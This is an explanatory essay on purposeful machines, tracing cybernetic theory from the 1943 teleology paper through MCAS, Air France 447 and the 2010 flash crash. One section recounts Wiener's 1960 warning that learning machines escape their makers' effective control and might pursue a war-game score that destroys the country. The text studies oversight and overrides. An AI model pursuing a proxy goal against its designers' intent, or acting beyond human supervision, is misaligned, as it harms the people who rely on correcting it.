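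| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The object also acts on where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse |

The argument of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" depends on the word "purposeful", which covers behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that this definition is vague, but defend it by appealing to the experience of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses the purpose of bringing it to the mouth, and the muscles then move without being directed individually.

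"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no preferred result. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A person can use a gun for a definite purpose but can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it steers towards the ship by itself.

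The paper divides purposeful behaviour into classes with and without feedback, but it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two classes differ in when the signals arrive. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, but the strike is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from eye to brain to muscle and alter it. A shell likewise receives no correction after firing, so the gunner needs prediction to make beforehand the corrections that feedback would otherwise make in flight.

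Continuous feedback can also fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, swinging more and more widely, like the governors Maxwell studied, until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, moves in a similar way. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but when it carries a glass of water towards the mouth, it swings more and more widely until the water spills. Because of this similarity, the three researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

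"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it runs towards where the mouse will be and has to extrapolate only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. On this scale, aiming an anti-aircraft gun is at least a second-order task. An animal's senses and nervous system limit what it can predict. A bloodhound following a scent learns where the trail is but nothing about timing, so it can't extrapolate. The paper considers it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog can't manage third-order or fourth-order prediction, and suggests that the apparent gap between people and other mammals might partly reflect a human capacity for higher orders.

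### How much continuity the paper establishes

According to the 1943 paper, whether scientists should always study machines and living things in the same way may depend on whether one group has a qualitatively distinct characteristic that the other lacks, and such differences "have not appeared so far". One group might still have narrow abilities that the other lacked. For example, no machine at the time could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolled on wheels.

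Rosenblueth and colleagues report "deep differences" in structure between organisms and machines. Organisms are made largely of big protein molecules and machines mainly of metal. Machines get much of their flexibility by doing one thing very fast, and organisms by doing many things at once. A television receiver of the time drew its picture one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time. A robot built to behave roughly like an animal might be faster and stronger, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary".

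The paper therefore supports the continuum argument less than its reputation suggests. It shows that one vocabulary can describe the outward behaviour of governors, torpedoes, cats and people. But deriving a base rate also depends on similarity of mechanism, which the classification leaves out. The classification also doesn't measure danger, since it puts both a steam-engine governor and a homing torpedo in the class with feedback.

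Wiener soon became less cautious than he had been in 1943. In November 1944, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked him whether other mental functions could be reduced to relations between input and output. Wiener asked for a list and offered to work through it, and Boring supplied 14 items.

### Stopped clocks and falling bricks

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he pointed out that a still object surrounded by moving ones would count as "behaving", since its relation to its surroundings changes. Najafi and Galison give his counterexamples to the definition of purpose: a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by. Each reaches a final condition that has a definite relation to another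 event or object, so an observer could interpret either as directed to a goal. Taylor also asked whether adding lead weights to the rim of a roulette wheel would make the wheel purposeful.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, answered within the year, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile or a predictor, which is active. They also offered their own example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, of a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, were guiding it.

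The car is a better answer than the concession about the wheel because it suggests a test, which is whether the object changes course when its target moves. The car turns to follow a man who jumps aside, but the brick does not follow a passer-by who steps out of its way. The distinction between active and passive behaviour excludes the pendulum, which returns to rest after a push but supplies no energy of its own. Taylor's examples therefore undermine the broad class of purposeful behaviour but barely affect the narrower class of behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The 1943 paper called this narrower class teleological, a word philosophers use for explanation by ends or purposes.

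Taylor granted in a rejoinder that the reply had cleared up some difficulties, but he was not satisfied, and he gave the positive account that his critics had said he lacked. He held that purposeful behaviour requires an agent that desires some future state and believes, at least tacitly, that its behaviour will bring it about. The car's mechanism would fail this test unless somebody ascribed beliefs and desires to it, which leads back to the dispute about thermostats between John McCarthy and John Searle.

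### Whose purpose is it?

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote a critique of cybernetics in 1953, objected that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo carries out the purpose of the navy that fired it. In Jonas's view, an animal has purposes because it has needs. It must eat to go on existing, whereas a feedback machine exists just as well when switched off. The animal therefore has a stake in what happens to it, and appetite or fear connects what it senses to what it does.

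Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, revives this criticism. He distinguishes the extrinsic purpose of a knife, which comes from its maker or user, from the intrinsic purpose of an organism that maintains itself and reproduces. He argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it, so an account of purpose that starts from artefacts reverses the order of explanation.

The reply about the car still partly applies here. Jonas may be right that the purpose belongs to whoever built or programmed the car, but the man on the road has to run either way. Whose purpose it is matters more to someone asking who is responsible or who could change it. Jonas's distinction is also easiest to apply when a designer wrote the goal in, which doesn't happen when a system acquires a goal through training.

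The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a more technical problem in 1959. Under the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation between the behaving object and some other object or event, but sometimes the other object doesn't exist. A cat can wait at a hole that has no mouse in it, and people have searched for the fountain of youth. Both behaviours are clearly purposeful, but there is no mouse or fountain for the cat or the explorers to be related to or receive signals from.

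This objection doesn't apply to a thermostat, because its goal is a temperature, and the set point is in the device whether or not the room ever gets warm. One could answer the objection for the cat in the same way, by locating its goal in something inside the cat. Ernst von Glasersfeld takes roughly this route in his essay *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, where he observes that past experience, not a future event, guides a person looking for lost car keys. But an observer who has to look inside the cat to find its goal is no longer classifying by outward behaviour alone.

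The torpedo has the same weakness in practice. During the war, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that homed on the sound of propellers. Whether a torpedo that hit a noisemaker had failed depends on whether its goal was the ship or the loudest sound. Its behaviour fits the loudest sound better, and only its designers' intentions favour the ship. Taylor had similarly argued that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Wiener later saw the danger in this same gap between what the designers wanted and what the mechanism pursued.

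### Wiener's warning of 1960 and Samuel's reply

Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore interrupt it whenever they like. The novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might come to dominate humanity. Wiener thought the machines of Butler's day had been far less hazardous because they involved only power, while the new ones involved a degree of thinking and communication. He concluded that "we cannot transfer to these new devices" the assumptions of a generation earlier.

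Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the games it has played and changes the weights to those that best fit the won games. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the IBM program could clearly beat the person who programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

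Wiener's concern about escape was that people might understand a machine's actions too late, not that the machine would rebel. He accepted that they might eventually understand anything it did. He described human supervision as a feedback process, and compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, a supervisor can have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from the unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

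A mistaken goal is harder to correct when a machine acts quickly. Wiener expected that armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch an attack. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine could achieve a winning score through actions that would destroy the country. He wrote that when people cannot interfere once an action has begun, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is what they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wiener had knowingly used squared error in place of hits in the predictor, but he could compare its forecasts with recorded flights before anyone built the gun's controls around them.

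Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", in a passage quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derived from them by the programmer's rules.

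Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he was right that it had no will, but Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. By allowing for subsidiary intentions, Samuel also concedes much of Wiener's point, since a machine can derive a harmful means from a harmless instruction by following exactly the rules it was given. The checkers program supports both men in a way, because Samuel wrote every rule by which it changed its weights but could not have predicted which weights would enable it to beat him.

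Wiener still held to the continuity he had defended in 1943. He described people and machines in terms of feedback, and he expected machines to keep improving, with no foreseeable limit on their level of logic. But he was much more worried than he had been in 1952, because he now held that learning and speed had made machines dangerous in a way that experience with older machines did not cover.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments written for an edition of Wiener's works, preferred Wiener's views of 1952 to his later worry, which Samuel called an "almost paranoid obsession." He judged the fears largely unjustified because computers had done so much good. But he also pointed out that Wiener's earlier calm had rested partly on the mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel's evidence was narrow too, because by his own account people had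 used computers mainly to store and process information, and the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully a reality. Two decades of mostly harmless computing had given little experience of the case Wiener feared, a fast machine whose actions nobody could undo.

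## Autopilots and automatic flight control

The autopilot that held the V-1 on course used gyroscopes, as did a device that Lawrence Sperry had demonstrated over the Seine thirty years earlier. In June 1914, Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat past the judges of a French safety competition with both hands in the air, and the device kept the aircraft level even as his mechanic climbed out onto a wing.

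A spinning gyroscope keeps pointing the same way when the aircraft around it tilts. Sperry's stabiliser used the angle between its gyroscopes and the airframe as the error signal, and servomotors moved the control surfaces until that angle was zero. The set point was level flight. The device decided only how far to move the controls, and the pilot could disconnect it and fly by hand.

A modern autopilot nests several such loops inside one another. If the pilot selects 35,000 feet and the aircraft is 100 feet low, the outermost loop converts the altitude error into a rate of climb, perhaps 300 feet a minute. The next loop converts that rate into a nose angle, and the innermost moves the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail, until the nose reaches that angle. The rate of climb decreases as the error shrinks. Another set of loops banks the wings to hold a heading, and a flight management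 computer can supply a new heading at each point on a route the crew has entered.

Pilots disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel or stick, and on most aircraft they can also do so by pulling hard enough on the controls. The autopilot disconnects by itself when its sensors give conflicting readings or when the aircraft leaves the conditions it was designed for.

Fly-by-wire computers work at a lower level than the autopilot. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner in which digital computers stood between the pilot's stick and the main control surfaces. *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, from Australia's nuclear science agency ANSTO, notes that removing the direct mechanical linkage has safety benefits but makes the integrity of the electronics critical. The computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and can limit the aircraft's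 response. In normal operation, they keep the bank below 67 degrees and the load on the wings below 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because above a certain angle the airflow breaks away from the wing and much of the lift disappears, which is called a stall.

These limits stop applying when the computers lose reliable data. No single switch turns them off, but a pilot can deliberately disable them by shutting down computers or sensor units one at a time. On Boeing's 777, by contrast, a pilot who pushes the controls hard enough can exceed the limits.

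| Layer | What it decides | How pilots switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sperry's stabiliser, 1914 | How far to move the controls to keep the aircraft level | Disconnect it and fly by hand |
| Autopilot | How to reach and hold the heading, altitude or route that the crew selects | Press a button, or overpower it |
| Airbus fly-by-wire computers | How to carry out a stick movement, and how much of it to allow | Shut down computers or sensor units; there is no single switch |
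| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, as first built | When to push the nose down, and for how long | Cut the power to the motor that trims the tail |

Automatic flight control is layered, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot is still flying with any automatic systems beneath it. On the 737 MAX, disconnecting the autopilot was one of the conditions for one such system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to activate.

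### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is the fourth generation of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher. At high angles of attack they added lift, which made the nose easier to pull up than certification rules allowed. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

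MCAS acted only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. When a sensor on the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. One activation could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, about half of the available nose-down travel, in just over nine seconds. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor reading was still high.

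With a working sensor, MCAS acts as ordinary negative feedback. It pushes the nose down, the angle of attack falls and MCAS stops. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, no movement of the aircraft can reduce the error. A thermostat with a stuck thermometer has the same fault, but the size of the heater limits how hot the room can get. Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in each activation but not the number of activations, so in practice MCAS could move it through its full range.

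The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) said in a fact sheet on its proposed reforms that this design went against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft.

In October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the nose kept pitching down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut power to the trim motor and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reported in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the crew's entry in the defect log was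 incomplete and nobody corrected the fault.

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning, 29 October, as Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections were not enough to offset it. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The Indonesian investigators blamed Boeing only in part. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in their report, and AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) groups them as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. But nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed, and Boeing had left it out of their manuals. A crew facing it for the first time had to work out that the trim was the problem while the stall warning shook the control column and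 the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

The Bali crew's survival shows that an effective override existed, and Boeing's safety case depended on pilots using it promptly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would react within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

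### The 132 days between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the trim motor. The directive did not name MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later and began work on new software. In December, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the reminder to pilots until the software was ready.

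On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and one of its angle-of-attack sensors failed almost at once. The crew cut the power to the trim motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

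The override that saved the Bali flight was therefore not enough over Ethiopia, even though the second crew knew more. Whether an override works can depend on the state the machine has already put the system in. The Ethiopian crew also had less time and height to spare, and they had left the engines at take-off power, which made the aircraft so fast.

China grounded the MAX the next day. Other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The two crashes had killed 346 people, and an Indonesian diver died during the recovery work. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that the rules needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

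Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes that MCAS needed few changes to make a false activation harmless. The new software compares readings from both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree. Aviation Today (2020) reports that MCAS is also limited to one nose-down command, and that a warning to pilots when the sensors disagree, previously part of an optional purchase, is now compulsory. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that a board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on the original certification, reviewed the changes. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after what The Washington Times (2020) called a 20-month review, and required pilots to train for the new system in simulators.

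Comparing sensors helps only when they fail differently. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at about the same angle during the climb from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working correctly, because it disagreed with the other two. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control, and they later switched off an air-data unit to disable the automatic stall protection.

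### Air France 447

Unlike MCAS, which kept acting when it should have stopped, the automation on Air France flight 447 disengaged as its designers intended. The crew of the Airbus A330, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, did not solve the problem this left them with.

At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure the aircraft's airspeed. The computers rejected the speed readings as unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected, and the fly-by-wire system removed the limit that would have prevented a stall. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

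The aircraft was then flying almost normally. Holding the nose angle and engine power roughly where they were would have kept it safe until the tubes cleared, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling the nose up for most of the descent, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

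The stall warning probably made things worse. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. But the computers treated angle-of-attack data as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was deepest in the stall. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning came back. A pilot guided by the alarm would therefore have been discouraged from lowering the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

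In its 2012 final report, BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and that the crew never identified the stall. Pilots seldom fly by hand at that height because the autopilot does it better and more economically.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this predicament 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process control and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable, and try to remove them where possible, introduce errors of their own into the machine. They also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, with little thought for how a person will do them.

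Automation usually leaves people with two tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

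Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of the current state of the process, which takes time to build up. A person who has been controlling the process by hand already has that knowledge, while one who has been watching has to acquire it quickly. Automatic control usually disengages because something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual after months or years of little practice. Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

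Bainbridge also pointed out that a controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, so that an operator can see trouble in time to act. Two years after her paper, an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by applying more and more control against the uneven thrust, until it had almost no more to apply. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

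Air France 447 closely fits Bainbridge's account, including the alarm that nobody could interpret. But other crews flying the A330 and the similar A340 had lost their speed readings in the same kind of ice and kept control, so such a handover does not have to fail. Keeping the autopilot on would not have been safe either, because an autopilot flying on false speed readings could have stalled or overstressed the aircraft. Bainbridge's argument explains why the handover is risky, and the other flights suggest that much of the outcome depends on training and luck.

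Regulators addressed the hardware faster than the training. Within three months, European regulators restricted the type of speed probe involved. After a turboprop airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in the same year, US regulators published a rule in 2013 requiring pilots to practise full stalls in simulators, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

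The autopilot stayed engaged throughout the JetBlue A320 upset near Tampa on 30 October 2025, and the fault was in the control layer below it. An A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. In a fault report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the airline named the second ELAC as the cause. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and considers it likely that this happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. The autopilot's altitude loop thus responded to the fault as it would to any other disturbance and returned the aircraft to its altitude.

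Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single event upset. In its message to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), Airbus identified only one recent software version, L104, as vulnerable and told them to return to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure before a pilot could override it.

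Airbus had introduced L104 as part of a safety programme. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, its purpose was to protect against loss of control in flight.

European and US regulators made the order compulsory the same day. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that it covered about 6,000 aircraft, or about 60% of the A320-family fleet in service. Most only needed the previous software reinstalled, but about 1,000 older aircraft were expected to need hardware changes. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours' work per aircraft, or $255 in labour. By the next morning, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to fix. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for more than a week. By 1 December, fewer than 100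 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft, but airlines may now install either L103+ or a later ELAC version that Airbus approves. It also requires airlines to amend the flight manual. The directive still describes the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and the US investigation had not closed when the preliminary report appeared.

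### Doubts about the cause

People who measure solar radiation have questioned Airbus's public explanation. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre, SIDC, points out that no burst of solar particles was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. A powerful solar storm did arrive on 11 November, when radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose to nearly ten times its normal level. Airlines were still flying the L104 software then, and Airbus's alert to operators mentions only the October event. That counts a little against intense radiation as the explanation, but a particle has to hit the right bit at the right moment, so a few hours of extra radiation need not have produced a second case.

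Software engineers wondered how an update could make a computer more vulnerable to a physical event. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) noticed that the order mentioned replacing computers and asked whether the new hardware might be more sensitive. If not, he thought, the new software might contain an action that a corrupted value could trigger. Airbus's instructions make the hardware explanation less likely, because on many aircraft mechanics kept the same computer and loaded the old software onto it. EASA (2026) has since attributed the susceptibility to a software update.

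Software can remove protection against errors. Programmers commonly store several copies of a critical value so that the computer can detect a flipped bit and restore the correct value. Pont (2025), in the same discussion, speculated that a larger program had left less memory for such copies. He was more surprised that no backup unit seemed to have caught the error. Aircraft designers usually have several channels make the same calculation and let the majority outvote a faulty one. Daniels (2026), an engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check. He offers this as a guess because Airbus had released no further details.

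There is also a dispute about whether radiation contributed to the incident. Passengers are suing JetBlue and Airbus, and AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation that the airline already knew of a fault that recurred when control switched between ELACs. The allegation is untested, and it is compatible with the radiation explanation, since a corrupted bit could have caused the switch. But according to SIDC, Airbus concluded that radiation was the cause by ruling out every other scenario in a test simulator, so the conclusion could be wrong if the list of scenarios was incomplete.

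An earlier case is a reason for caution. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) called the JetBlue event "uncannily similar". However, Australian investigators judged a single event upset extremely unlikely in the Qantas case. They found that one of three sensor units had sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack data, and that two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could get past the filter in the flight-control software. Nobody had foreseen that pattern, and Airbus rewrote the algorithm.

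Airlines returned their A320s to software with a long service record, which they could do without knowing what had flipped the bit, or whether one had flipped at all. That removes the danger if the weakness is specific to L104, as Airbus and EASA say it is. If the fault lies in the switchover between computers and older versions share it, the recall may have left it in place.

The response was also fast partly because there was an earlier version to return to. Regulators acted within a month of an incident that killed nobody, whereas the MAX flew for 132 days after a crash that killed 189 people. MCAS had no earlier version to return to in 2018, so the FAA could remove the danger at once only by grounding a new and commercially important aircraft, which it did not do until after the second crash.

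### Fatal accidents by aircraft generation

Airbus sorts airliners into four generations in its yearly statistical analysis of accidents. The first is the early jets of the 1950s and 1960s. The second had more integrated autopilots, and the third, from the 1980s, added electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth has fly-by-wire computers that limit what the pilot can command. Recent editions put the ten-year average rate of fatal accidents at roughly 0.2 per million flights for the third generation and about half that or less for the fourth. The second generation's rate is several times higher than the third's. The largest improvement from the third generation to the fourth is in loss-of-control accidents, which the limits on pilot commands are meant to prevent.

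Airbus has an interest in this result because every airliner it now sells belongs to the fourth generation. The comparison is also observational, and other things changed over the same decades. Airlines fitted devices that warn of approaching terrain and of other aircraft, engines became more reliable, and simulators improved. Airlines also taught junior pilots to challenge captains and began to analyse data from routine flights for early signs of trouble. Old aircraft tend to go to poorer airlines in countries with weaker oversight, which raises the rate for their generation regardless of their cockpit equipment.

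Flying became safer across the whole fleet. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation surely contributed, as the drop in loss-of-control accidents suggests, but neither set of figures measures how much.

Rates for a whole generation can also hide a dangerous model. Airbus counts the 737 MAX in the third generation because its main controls are not fly-by-wire. By March 2019, MAX aircraft had made about half a million flights and had two fatal crashes, a rate of about four per million flights. With so few crashes the rate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per million. Even the low end is more than twice the rate for its generation, so an insurer who priced the MAX on its generation's record would probably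 have charged far too little.

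## Algorithmic trading

Pilots facing MCAS had a few minutes to override it. Someone supervising a trading program may have far less time, because a fast program can respond to a price change in under ten microseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button, which is 25,000 times as long.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trading program receives messages about changes to the book and about completed trades, and it keeps track of what it already holds. It uses this information to decide whether to send, change or cancel an order, at what price and for what quantity. Distance limits how quickly a program can react to prices elsewhere. US share-index futures trade on computers near Chicago and most US shares trade on computers in New Jersey, about 1,200 km away, so a price takes at least four milliseconds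 to travel between them, even at the speed of light.

Some trading programs decide much less than others. With an execution program, a person chooses what to sell and how much, and the program splits the sale into small orders to limit how far the sale pushes down the price.

A market-making program offers to buy and sell the same share, perhaps at $99.99 and $100.01, and earns the two-cent difference when both trades go through. It is a feedback controller for its holdings, with a set point near zero. After buying too many shares, it lowers both prices, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. If it holds 1,000 shares when the price drops by 50 cents, it loses $500 and has to buy and resell 25,000 shares to earn that back.

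Programmers write the rules for some trading algorithms. For a learned strategy, they instead supply a measure of success, usually profit, and training on past or simulated markets produces the rules. The best-documented market failures involve rules that people wrote.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. E-Mini contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Offers to buy them had shrunk by 55% since the morning, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarises a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

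The company used an execution program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

On an ordinary day, high volume suggests that a market can absorb more selling, but volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little, were probably the first to buy from the sell program. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them with one another. The sell program responded to the rising volume by selling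 faster, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

A simplified calculation shows how this could become positive feedback. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to five trades within the minute. Those five trades prompt it to sell 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 of a contract in the next minute, so the effect dies away. If each contract leads to 15 trades, the figure is 1.35, and the program's selling grows by about a third every minute even if nobody else sells. The effect becomes self-sustaining at about 11 trades per contract.

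The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45, then another 1.7% in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13. By 2:45:28, offers to buy were below 1% of their morning level. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level. If such a chain would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, the exchange stops matching orders. Traders can still enter, change and cancel them, and trading reopens with an auction. After the pause the price steadied and then rose, while the sell program continued until about 2:51.

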